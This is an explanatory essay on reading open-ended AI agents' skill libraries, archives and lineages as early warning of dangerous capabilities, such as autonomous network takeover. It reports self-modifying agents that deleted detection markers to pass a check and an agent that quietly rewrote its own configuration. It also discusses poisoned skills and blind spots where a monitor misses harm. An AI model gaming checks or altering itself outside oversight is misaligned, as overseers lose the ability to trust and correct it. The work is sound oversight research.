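# Reading the stored skills and environments of open-ended AI agents for early signs of dangerous capabilities

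## What open-ended agents store, and why an overseer would read it

An open-ended AI system keeps producing new tasks, behaviours or designs without a fixed final goal. In most machine learning, researchers choose a problem, such as labelling photographs or winning at Go, define a score for success, and train a network until the score stops improving. The designers of an open-ended system instead set up conditions in which new results keep appearing. The system stores some of those results and builds later ones from them. People can read what is stored, so an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for keeping the system safe, might use it to notice a dangerous capability (one that would let the system, or someone using it, cause severe harm) while it is still developing.

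### Search without a finishing line

Researchers give up the fixed goal mainly because reaching a hard result often depends on first finding others that look nothing like it. They call these earlier results stepping stones, and a search that keeps only what raises its score will discard many of them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point to natural evolution, which produced both the problem of eating leaves high up in trees and the giraffe that solves it. They wanted an algorithm that would likewise pose its own problems while solving them.

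Definitions of open-endedness vary. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if its products keep surprising the observer, yet studying earlier products helps the observer predict later ones (the formal version measures both by prediction error). For example, a system that designs aircraft would be open-ended for an aerospace engineering student, who would find its designs both new and instructive. It would not be open-ended for a mouse, which would learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien with vast aerospace knowledge, who would find nothing new in them.

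The Go program AlphaGo counts as open-ended under this definition because it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied its earlier ones. Its goal was fixed, though, so this definition differs slightly from the plain one about goals. The definition is still useful for oversight because an overseer is also an observer. Reading the stored items helps her only if she can learn from them, and even then she should expect later items to surprise her.

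Real systems meet either definition only to a degree. According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA, an agent trained on billions of variations of games in a simulated 3D world, showed little that was new after about a month. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) place current agents on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones. They also explain that the missing goal matters for safety because an overseer can at least predict that a system maximising a fixed reward will tend towards high-reward behaviour. Without the reward, the overseer loses that basis for prediction, so an inspection that finds this month's products harmless is rather weak evidence about next month's.

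### The loop and the four kinds of record

The systems differ a good deal in their details, but most of them repeat some version of the same loop:

1. Propose. The system takes something it has stored and varies it, or invents a new task suited to its present abilities.
2. Attempt. It tries the task or runs the variation, usually in a simulator or a sealed-off computing environment.
3. Check. A score, a set of tests or a second AI model judges the result.
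4. Store. The system keeps results that pass some rule, for instance that they beat a rival or merely that they work.
5. Build. The next round starts from the enlarged store.

An overseer should closely examine the check that determines which items an agent stores, because only those items will be available to read. The store will fill with items that don't work if the check is careless, and will lack working ones if it is too narrow.

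The record is all the stored items and logs that the loop leaves for an overseer to read. It comes in four main kinds, and the easiest to picture is a grid of behaviours. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that can search through robot designs and keep the fastest robot it finds for each combination of height and weight. Such a grid is one form of archive, the stored set of solutions or agents from which a search picks its next starting points.

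A skill library holds procedures, written as code or instructions, that an agent retrieves for later tasks. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 to play Minecraft and saves working programs under names such as craftStoneShovel and combatZombieWithSword.

An environment archive holds the tasks or worlds that a system has generated for itself. POET, for example, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot while training controllers that walk the robot through them.

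The fourth kind is a lineage, the chain of parents and changes that led to a stored item. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own source code to produce offspring, which then edit theirs, so the agents form a family tree.

None of these stores keeps everything. MAP-Elites discards a robot when a faster one takes its cell, and Voyager saves only programs that have passed its own check. POET drops its oldest courses from the active set once the set is full. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can no longer edit code. If someone kept the logs, they may still contain what the stores leave out.

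### Why read it at all

The alternative to reading an agent's stored skills is to test the agent. A neural network's abilities are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet list those abilities by inspecting the weights. Evaluators have to give the network well-chosen tasks and infer from the results what else it can do. The joint statement *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of such evaluation as nascent and notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after deployment.

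Stored skills are easier to access. Each is a separate item added at a particular time, so an overseer who saves dated copies of the store can see which skills it held on a given date. Much of the content is ordinary Python or English. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) likewise says that people can inspect an agent's whole harness from outside and edit it. "Harness" here means the prompts, tools, memory and skill libraries that surround a model and turn it into an agent.

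The other attraction is that the system uses what it stores. This matters a great deal, since a diary that the agent never consulted would be poor evidence of what the agent can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine supplies the most striking figures. Zhang and colleagues took the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, and ran it first inside the original agent code and then inside the best code that the search had found. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the model solved 19.0% in the original code and 59.5% in the evolved code. The weights were identical. An evaluator who tested the model only in the plain version would have missed about two thirds of what it could do in the other, and the whole difference lay in code that anyone with access could have read. (The ability in question was fixing bugs, so this is evidence about where an ability can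 sit, and none at all about whether a reader would recognise a dangerous one.)

Voyager's results are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues gave it four unfamiliar tasks in a fresh Minecraft world, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all twelve attempts with its skill library and in eleven without it, though more slowly. A diamond pickaxe, for example, took an average of 19 rounds of prompting with the library and 36 without it. Most of the ability was therefore already in GPT-4, and the library made it quicker to use.

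Chen and colleagues report a similar, more recent result. On SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark of written skills, skills written by humans raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. A library that doesn't improve an agent's performance is a weak guide to the agent's abilities, although it may still show what the agent has been attempting. How much a store reveals will therefore vary between systems, so an overseer would want to test the agent with and without its store before using the contents to judge its abilities.

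Reading an agent system's records has already helped its overseers at least once. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, describes an experiment in which the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have used software tools. Some agents scored well by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. The researchers caught this quickly because the lineage showed every change. However, this was cheating rather than a dangerous capability, and they found it by looking, as Sakana AI describes no alarm set beforehand.

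Sheth and colleagues relay a case in which an instance of OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the resulting drift in its behaviour only two weeks later. The evidence was in a plain text file the whole time, but nobody was reading it.

The record may not show a dangerous capability, either because the system discarded the relevant item or because the capability is latent, meaning the system could use it but no stored item shows it. Skills that are harmless alone may also be dangerous when an agent combines them, so an overseer who checks each item separately can miss the danger.

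### From artificial life to skill files

Open-ended search developed in artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of evolution in software. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, self-copying programs evolved in a shared computer memory. Parasites soon emerged, followed by parasites that preyed on them. There was little reason to worry about where this might lead until machine-learning researchers took up the same ideas with far more computing power and the explicit aim of general intelligence.

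In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone could control the products of an open-ended search. They argued that the designer influences the outcome only indirectly. In an ordinary search, she writes down roughly what she wants and the algorithm optimises it. In an open-ended search, she sets incentives that she guesses will lead to good results, so she is more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. What the algorithm rewards can differ from what she ideally wants, including safety, and the agents that emerge may pursue something different from either. Evolution, for example, rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, which people used to invent birth control and avoid reproducing.

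Ecoffet and colleagues see benefits as well as harm in this drift. They argue that much of what people value exists because humans escaped the incentive that shaped them, so a safety programme that binds agents tightly to an objective could forfeit the benefits of open-endedness. But loose control also has risks. They compare a society that shares every scientific finding freely, including better methods of killing people, with one where a central agency controls all research and probably stunts it. The historical evidence on steering such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused great ecological damage.

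Two of their suggestions come close to reading the record. The first was human selection, in which people choose which products of the search get to reproduce. Because people are slow and expensive, learned models of human preferences might make some of the choices. The second was automatic interpretability, meaning methods that would work out how a newly invented design functions without inordinate human effort. They also proposed a benchmark for steering a search past unwanted behaviours. They acknowledged how little anyone knew and offered "few confident recommendations".

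Ecoffet and colleagues worried about interpretability because they assumed that search would invent strange new kinds of network. So far, though, in Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model stays fixed and the search changes only the text and code around it, which a programmer can read with no special method. That makes the changing part of the system much easier to oversee than they had reason to expect, although the model itself is as opaque as ever.

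Voyager's library also has many practical successors. Chen and colleagues describe a skill in current agents as typically a natural-language procedure with executable code, which the agent loads when needed. Each skill is stored as a folder. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing these folders, lists a main file called SKILL.md, scripts, configuration files and anything the skill downloads from elsewhere. The audit mainly checks whether a skill's behavior matches its description.

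Most existing work on reading skills is concerned with strangers planting malicious content in skills that other people will install. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, lists many safety studies on poisoned skills, hidden instructions and similar problems, including one that examined about 31,000 skills and found 26.1% of them vulnerable. These studies show that people and programs can read skill files in bulk, but not that anyone can tell from the files whether an agent is becoming more dangerous through its own efforts.

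Human readers may also overlook a skill's instructions. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026), only one of 11 respondents mentioned reading them. After the exercise, another respondent pointed out that the code can be harmless while the instructions call for something dangerous. Eleven people are too few to support a general claim about readers, but an overseer who reads only the code would still miss such instructions.

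### Still a proposal

No published study appears to have directly tested using these records as an alarm for dangerous capabilities, but Sheth and colleagues recommend something similar. Cheap monitors would screen everything an open-ended system generates and pass doubtful cases to more capable, more expensive ones, and people could filter which products go on to the next round. The researchers present this as a research direction and warn that it is hard to trace a given result back through such a system.

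*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves by writing skills, is the closest thing to a test. An AI judge audits each new or revised skill in successive saved copies of the library, and scores the skill's text whether or not the agent did any harm on that occasion. Scores run from 1, for a safe procedure of suitable scope, to 5, for an explicit and mandatory unsafe policy. If a skill scores 3 or higher, the judge also scores how far the unsafe instruction extends beyond the task that produced it and how legitimate it would look to a reviewer. The most legitimate-looking skills pass for ordinary backup or compliance practice.

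An alarm would need regular scores of successive copies, but this score measures bad habits rather than capability. An agent can drop a verification step or take a permission wider than the task requires without becoming any more capable. A carefully scoped skill for finding holes in computer networks might score well even if it greatly expanded what the agent could do. A direct test would take a run in which a system acquired a worrying ability, or a harmless stand-in for one, and give readers only the copies saved beforehand. It would then count how often they raised the alarm in time and how often they raised a false alarm.

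## Choosing the warning signs before looking

Readers in such a test would first have to agree on what counts as a warning. After a disaster, almost any earlier item in the record can look like a sign of it, and a library of several thousand skills will always contain a few that look odd. An overseer should therefore write down her warning signs before she opens the record. Each sign is a tripwire, which is an observable condition, chosen in advance, that triggers a fixed response.

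Hughes and colleagues set a similar rule in the theory of open-endedness. Their observer must choose how she will score her predictions without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise she could discard the system's products, make up her own, and declare the system open-ended because of them.

### What a stored item can reveal

An item may show that the system has a particular ability. Suppose a coding agent saves a program that lists every machine on a network, and the program has passed its check. The agent can list machines, at least on networks like the one used in the check. An overseer can confirm this by running the program on a sealed test network.

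An item may also contain an unsafe procedure, which will do harm if the agent reuses it. An example is a skill that frees disk space by deleting backups without asking. The agent could already delete files, so the skill gives it no new ability, but it is now likely to delete backups whenever a disk fills up. The audit in *Practice Makes Unsafe* looked for such faults.

A series of stored items can show a direction of search, meaning that the system is getting closer to an ability it doesn't yet have. For example, an agent might set itself tasks about listing machines in one week, finding machines with outdated software in the next, and logging in to them in the third. Each task is harmless on a test network, and an overseer who sees only today's library may not notice the progression. To see it, she needs snapshots (dated copies of the whole record) stored where the system can't change them.

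These signs differ in lead time, the time between a warning and the moment the dangerous capability is usable. Only a direction of search can appear before the ability itself, but it is the weakest evidence because an open-ended search wanders and may suddenly drop a topic. A working program is much stronger evidence, but the agent already has the ability by the time it saves the program. An unsafe procedure can cause harm the next time the agent loads it, even if the agent has gained no new ability.

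### Breaking a threat into steps

An overseer can gain time by watching for precursors, the lesser abilities that a dangerous capability requires and that she can observe earlier. To find them, she starts from the harm and works backwards, asking at each stage what an attacker must already be able to do. Security engineers draw the answers as an attack tree. Irregular, a commercial evaluator of AI models, uses these trees in its *CyScenarioBench* to record the preconditions and dependencies of each step in an attack.

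The trees have branches because an attacker usually has more than one way in. One who can buy a password doesn't need to guess it, so an alarm on password guessing would miss him. The most useful precursors are the ones that every branch requires, such as the ability to chain steps together. According to Irregular, models commonly do well on single tasks, such as analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. An overseer with a checklist of separate skills would therefore need another entry for the ability to combine them in one long run.

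The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a long ladder of this kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt.

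Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's next model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

### How much warning half the steps gave

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Someone who had set a tripwire at half the steps and tested each model on release would have had about two months' warning. The true interval was shorter, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

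The averages also obscure how little the unfinished attempts had changed. Three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. An overseer who saw only those seven runs would have concluded that little had changed since February. The best attempt is better to watch than the average because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

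Performance on early steps poorly predicted performance on later ones. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. AISI cannot tell from such a stall whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

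A stall can also hide abilities further up the ladder. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure was no evidence about the industrial ones. A newer saved version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

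Extrapolating from a trend would have given a late warning too. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then exceeded both trends.

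Completing the whole range is less worrying if it counts as one precursor among others. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so finishing it doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

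OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability concerns hardened targets. On 7 August 2026, four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level. Four months is a rough figure because it compares different companies' models and because OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached the level.

Lead time also depends on who would use the capability. AISI found that the leading models anyone can download now trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders. So a warning that comes too late to prevent a capability may still come before most attackers can get it.

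These intervals all come from testing separate models, which companies release every few months. An open-ended agent might add useful skills every hour, and nobody has measured how quickly such an agent climbs a ladder like this.

### The thresholds that developers already use

Developers set their own warning thresholds but apply them mainly to test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research non-profit METR, compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of capability, which the developers compare with evaluation results.

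Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest account of early warning. Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to that level. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", which should be triggered if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

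The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, and its proper size depends on how often the company tests. If the company ran full assessments every six months, the alert threshold would have to be low enough that six months of progress could not carry a model past the critical level. On The Last Ones, an alert threshold at half the steps would have been too high for that schedule, because models went from completing half the steps to completing the whole attack in about two months. Google says it may test more often or move its thresholds if progress speeds up.

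In April 2026 Google also added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks at lower levels of capability. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to machine-learning research and misalignment, but not yet to cyber attacks.

A framework like this is somewhat poorly suited to an agent whose store of skills keeps growing. Google looks for material changes in capability when a round of post-training ends, but an agent with a fixed model can add skills for months without any training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results show how much the code around a model can affect capability. Google tries to give models suitable supporting software during tests, which would help if the testers used the agent's current skill library. It also lets alert thresholds draw on "other sources of information", so a reading of the agent's record could count.

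OpenAI's framework has fewer levels. The company dropped Low and Medium from its first version and kept only High and Critical. Every new model was at least Medium by then, so the lower levels no longer affected any decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, regrets the change because the lower levels had helped people place a model on a scale, which is also what an overseer wants from a precursor.

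A tripwire needs an agreed test for every term in it, including vague ones such as "autonomy". Otherwise, people can interpret the same condition differently after the event, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards its framework required when the model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, which the model had not demonstrated (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). OpenAI has since announced that it is rewriting the framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

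### How far ahead a reader can see

Using a ladder means assuming that the route to a danger is known, but open-ended search may take a route that nobody expects. The formal definition of open-endedness helps show how serious this problem is.

In the version that Sheth and colleagues use, a system produces items A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on. An observer who has read everything up to time t is in a state of knowledge M_t, from which she predicts later items. Write L(M_t, A_u) for her expected error on item u. The system shows novelty if

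for all t < u, there is some v > u such that L(M_t, A_v) > L(M_t, A_u).

It is learnable if

for all t < u < v, L(M_u, A_v) < L(M_t, A_v).

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at time t, then for any later item, a still later one will be harder for her to predict. Under the learnability condition, an observer who has read more of the history predicts the same item with less error than one who has read less.

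Suppose an overseer studies the record in January and never looks again. Every future item will be followed by one that is harder for her, but the formula doesn't specify when it will come or how much harder it will be, and the increases could be tiny. So the definition doesn't guarantee that her long-range forecasts will be good or prove that they will be bad.

Learnability implies that an observer who has read everything before an item predicts it with the smallest error, so an overseer benefits from continuing to read. This supports short-range warning, but the smallest error may still be large. In one toy system, the error is u − t, where u is the position of the item being predicted and t is the number of items read so far. The error depends only on how far ahead the item is, and a reader who is up to date always misses the next item by 1. In another system, the error is u − t/2. Both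 systems satisfy both conditions, but in the second an up-to-date reader misses item 10 by 5.5 and item 100 by 50.5.

Under this definition, short-range warning is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and someone has to measure whether a given system provides it. An overseer can do this with little effort by writing down what she expects in the next batch of items and scoring her predictions when it arrives.

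An observer also has to remember what she has read. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once she forgets what a derivative is, having read about it no longer helps her understand the chain rule, and the articles stop being learnable for her. An AI observer with a larger memory might keep learning from a system long after its human overseers no longer could.

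Sheth and colleagues extend the notation from surprise to safety. Let R_t(A_u) be the harm that the observer, knowing what she knows at time t, expects from item u. She accepts an item if this risk is no greater than some limit ε. Temporal safety certification, meaning a judgement of safety that is supposed to hold over time, fails if there are times t < u < v such that

R_t(A_u) ≤ ε and R_t(A_v) > ε.

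In the formula, the observer passes one item and a later one exceeds the limit. Read literally, this is a fairly mild failure, because both estimates rest on what she knew at time t. She already expects the later item to be too risky, so she could refuse to certify the system. The failure would be worse if she expected both items to be safe and learned otherwise only after reading more.

Novelty alone doesn't imply either kind of failure, because its definition doesn't mention harm and a system could keep surprising people harmlessly. But an overseer can't assume that the surprises will stay harmless, so she should give any all-clear an expiry date, based on how far ahead her scored predictions have held up.

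### The stepping-stone objection

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman make a more worrying argument about stepping stones in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). Early computers needed vacuum tubes, for instance, but the people who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Stanley and Lehman conclude that people who want great discoveries should collect whatever is new and interesting. If designers cannot recognise the stepping stones to something they want, an overseer may also fail to recognise those that lead to a capability she fears.

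Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, each generated by a small neural network. A visitor chose the pictures she liked, the site produced variations on them, and other visitors could continue from any picture she published. Starting from simple shapes, people arrived at recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars, mostly without setting out to find them. Stanley bred a car from another visitor's picture of an alien face, whose eyes moved down and became the wheels. Sheth and colleagues borrow the phrase "finding needles in a haystack" from Picbreeder's creators to describe how rare such pictures are among all the possible ones.

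In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley tested whether an automatic search could find such pictures by aiming at them. They used pictures that visitors had already found as targets, and ran a search that used the same kind of network and rewarded likeness to the target. The search could not reproduce the more complex pictures, even with far more generations than the visitors had needed. Visitors had already shown that these pictures could be reached, so the search failed because it used likeness as a guide.

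A monitor that scored every stored picture by how much it looked like a car would have made the same mistake, giving the alien face a low score and missing the car's direct ancestor. This is strong evidence against searching a record for things that look like the danger, which is one obvious way to read it.

It is weaker evidence against precursors, because those depend on what a danger requires, and a picture of a car requires very little. A car might descend from a face or from nearly anything else with two round patches. Nobody can take over a network without getting into the machines on it, however strange the route that led to the ability. Woolley and Stanley's search also had to find the whole path from the beginning, whereas an overseer needs to notice only one step near the end. Pictures late in the car's ancestry presumably did look like cars, so even likeness might have given a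 short warning. (Wang and colleagues' work on POET offers evidence about stepping stones in generated obstacle courses, where the stored courses make the path easier to follow.)

### Recognising arrival

The usual reply to Stanley and Lehman is that people already know many of the capabilities they fear. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability, for example, includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. An overseer can test for that without having foreseen any of the stepping stones, so she may recognise the capability when it arrives even if she could not tell it was approaching.

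Testing for a dangerous ability after it appears can still be valuable. If the agent works in a sealed environment, its overseer may have time to act before the agent first uses the ability outside. But the test has to be hard enough. The six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite no longer distinguish the best models, since Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt.

The reply is least convincing for dangers that nobody has described. Google derives its critical levels from foreseeable paths to harm, but open-ended systems are attractive partly because they find things people did not foresee. Hughes and colleagues argue that a full solution must actively alert people to unexpected and possibly important results. A list of known dangers cannot do this alone, so it needs an entry for any skill or environment the reader can't explain.

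### A sample watchlist

The list below is for a coding agent that saves its skills and sets its own tasks inside a sealed environment. The danger is that the agent could take over a company's network without human help. The overseer has built a small test network that the agent has never seen, and she takes a snapshot every week. The numbers are illustrative, and she would have to adjust them after seeing how many false alarms they cause.

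| Watch for | Kind of sign | Condition, fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping a network | Ability | A saved skill lists most of the machines on the test network |
| Getting into other machines | Ability | A saved skill gains access to a test machine for which nobody gave the agent a password |
| Chaining steps | Ability | The best of ten attempts completes a third of the steps to takeover |
| Ignoring limits | Unsafe procedure | A skill's code or instructions tell the agent to skip a confirmation or to act on machines outside its task |
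| Growing interest in access | Direction of search | The share of self-set tasks about entering other machines doubles within four snapshots |
| Unexplained items | Unknown | Two readers cannot work out in an hour what a frequently reused skill is for |
| Failing forecasts | Expiry of the all-clear | The overseer's predictions about the next snapshot get worse three times in a row |

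## Reading an archive of behaviours

Several entries on that watchlist concern how close an agent has come to a limit. This is fairly easy to see in a grid of behaviours, because an overseer can decide in advance which cells would be dangerous and watch the cells around them.

### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

To build such a grid with MAP-Elites, the algorithm from Mouret and Clune, the user first chooses a measure of quality, such as a robot's speed. She also chooses a behaviour descriptor, meaning the few measured features that decide which cell a result belongs in. For a robot these might be its height, its weight and the energy it uses per metre. She cuts the range of each feature into intervals, which divides the whole space into cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

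1. Generate some random designs, test them, and put each in its cell. If several fall in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, with the same chance for each.
3. Copy the design in that cell with random changes. (Some versions combine two designs.)
4. Run the new design and measure its quality p′ and its descriptor b′.
5. Find the cell for b′. If the cell is empty, or its occupant's quality is lower than p′, store the new design there and delete any occupant. Otherwise delete the new design.
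6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

In this default version, a filled cell never empties and its recorded quality never falls. Growth alone is not a warning sign, because the algorithm tries to fill every cell, including the dangerous ones. An emptied cell or a lower score is more suspicious, because it means something other than the algorithm's steps has changed the archive.

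Mouret and Clune give two reasons why a cell in the grid may stay empty. Either no design has that combination of features (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight), or such a design exists and the search hasn't found it. The grid looks the same in both cases, so an empty cell for a dangerous behaviour doesn't show that the system is incapable of it.

### What an overseer can read in it

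A newly filled cell shows that the system has produced that kind of behaviour at least once. If the overseer has marked some cells as forbidden, she can also count how quickly the cells bordering them fill. If the system logs the parent of each design, she can see which parts of the grid the designs in those bordering cells came from. She has to ask for that log, because the basic algorithm stores only designs and their scores.

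Watching the border makes sense only if new designs usually descend from nearby ones. Mouret and Clune checked this with small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. They sorted the networks into a 512 by 512 grid by connection cost and by how much they divided into separate modules. Most of the stored networks they sampled had a parent in the same region of the grid, and none had a parent more than halfway across it. But many of the networks that performed well came from a parent a medium distance away. When the researchers traced four networks back to their earliest ancestors, the lineages often passed through very different regions.

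The border can therefore give a short warning, while a design's remote ancestors may have been almost anywhere, as the stepping-stone argument would suggest. (Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments, so the details deserve some caution.)

Distance on the grid can also be misleading. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that the best designs probably sit close together in the space of possible designs, even when their behaviours are spread across the grid. If so, a small change to a design can change its behaviour a lot. For example, changing one number in a script that contacts one server could make it contact fifty.

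### An invented example

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes bugs and stores its working scripts in a grid. The figures below are invented. Quality is the percentage of test bugs that a script fixes. The grid's axes are the number of outside machines a script contacts and the number of files it reads outside its assigned folder. The overseer fears that a script might collect files in bulk and send them elsewhere, so she forbids the four cells in which a script contacts at least six machines and reads at least 100 outside files. She calls the five cells that touch this region the border.

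She sets her tripwire before the search starts and takes a snapshot every week. The search will pause if scripts fill three of the five border cells, or if any script lands in the forbidden region. A forbidden script's score doesn't matter, because the score measures bug fixing, and a script that fixes bugs poorly may still be good at copying files.

This is the fourth snapshot. Each filled cell shows the current score and the week in which the cell was first filled.

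| Outside files read | 0 machines | 1 machine | 2–5 machines | 6–20 machines | Over 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | empty | empty | border: empty | forbidden: empty | forbidden: empty |
| 100–999 | empty | empty | border: 34 (week 4) | forbidden: empty | forbidden: empty |
| 10–99 | 36 (week 2) | 44 (week 3) | border: 52 (week 3) | border: 32 (week 4) | border: empty |
| 1–9 | 38 (week 1) | 42 (week 1) | 48 (week 2) | 46 (week 4) | empty |
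| 0 | 40 (week 1) | 44 (week 1) | 46 (week 2) | 50 (week 3) | empty |

The total number of filled cells rises steadily by three a week, from 4 to 7, 10 and 13. But the number on the border goes from 0 in the first two weeks to 1 in week 3 and 3 in week 4. The alarm goes off in week 4, while the forbidden region is still empty.

The overseer shouldn't wait another week, because each border cell that fills makes further attempts next to the forbidden region more frequent. MAP-Elites picks every filled cell as a parent equally often, so the share of new scripts with a border parent equals the border's share of filled cells. That share was 1 in 10 after week 3 and is now 3 in 13, or about 23%.

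Her border may still be too thin. It is only one cell wide, so a script in the cell for one machine and 1–9 files could jump over it by moving two columns and two rows. That is less than halfway across such a coarse grid, so Mouret and Clune's finding about parents wouldn't rule out the jump. Finer cells and a wider border would help, though changing one number in a script could still move it past the border.

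She should also look at the border cell for 2–5 machines and 10–99 files, where the script's score has risen from 30 in week 3 to 52 now. Some such jumps are luck, because an algorithm that keeps the highest score it has seen will favour designs that got an easy test. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) reports this effect in a simulated walking task, where designs that MAP-Elites had kept did worse when retested.

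To estimate the size of the effect, suppose fifty scripts land in this cell, each able to fix 30% of bugs in the long run, and each is scored on 50 freshly drawn bugs. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The best of fifty such scores will on average be a little over two standard deviations above the true rate, so the cell's best score would be roughly 44 even though no script had improved. A score of 52 is probably more than luck, but she should retest the script to make sure, preferably on a copy outside the search. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, a version of MAP-Elites that tested each design repeatedly before storing it did surprisingly poorly, perhaps because it rejected unreliable designs that could have led to better ones.

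The overseer can do all of this even if the agent doesn't use MAP-Elites. She can run its stored items in a sealed environment and sort them into her own grid. Rainbow Teaming, a method published in 2024, uses such a grid, with risk category as one axis, to map the failures of language models. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar approach to find varied faults in agents trained by trial and error. Both look for faults in a finished model, but an early warning depends on comparing a changing system with its own past.

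### What the same grid can hide

A script that stays in its folder and contacts nobody could still be writing a program that breaks into other computers, since writing one requires no outside machine or file. The script would fall in the bottom left cell, which looks like the safest on the grid, because the overseer chose axes that measure only movement. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) makes the general point that a collection can be highly diverse on one set of features and poorly diverse on others, and that no single set captures every interesting difference. The number of filled cells may therefore be a poor measure of how much the scripts vary in the abilities she fears.

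If an analyst adds an axis to the archive's grid for every danger she can think of, the number of cells grows exponentially. With five intervals per axis, two axes give 25 cells, six give 15,625 and ten give nearly 10 million. On a grid that large, almost every new script fills a new cell, so a newly filled cell means very little. Several small grids, each built around one danger, would be easier to read, but they would miss behaviours that are alarming only because they combine features from different grids.

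A single cell can also cover very different behaviours. The cell for 6–20 machines and no outside files might hold a script that downloads software from eight public servers. A script that tries stolen passwords on eight of the company's own machines belongs in the same cell, and the grid would keep whichever fixed more bugs. Splitting the cell by number of machines wouldn't separate the two, because both scripts contact eight. It would help where behaviours differ in degree, and Mouret and Clune describe a version of MAP-Elites that starts with large cells and subdivides them during the search. To separate behaviours that differ in kind, the overseer needs another feature, such as whether the agent had permission to use each machine.

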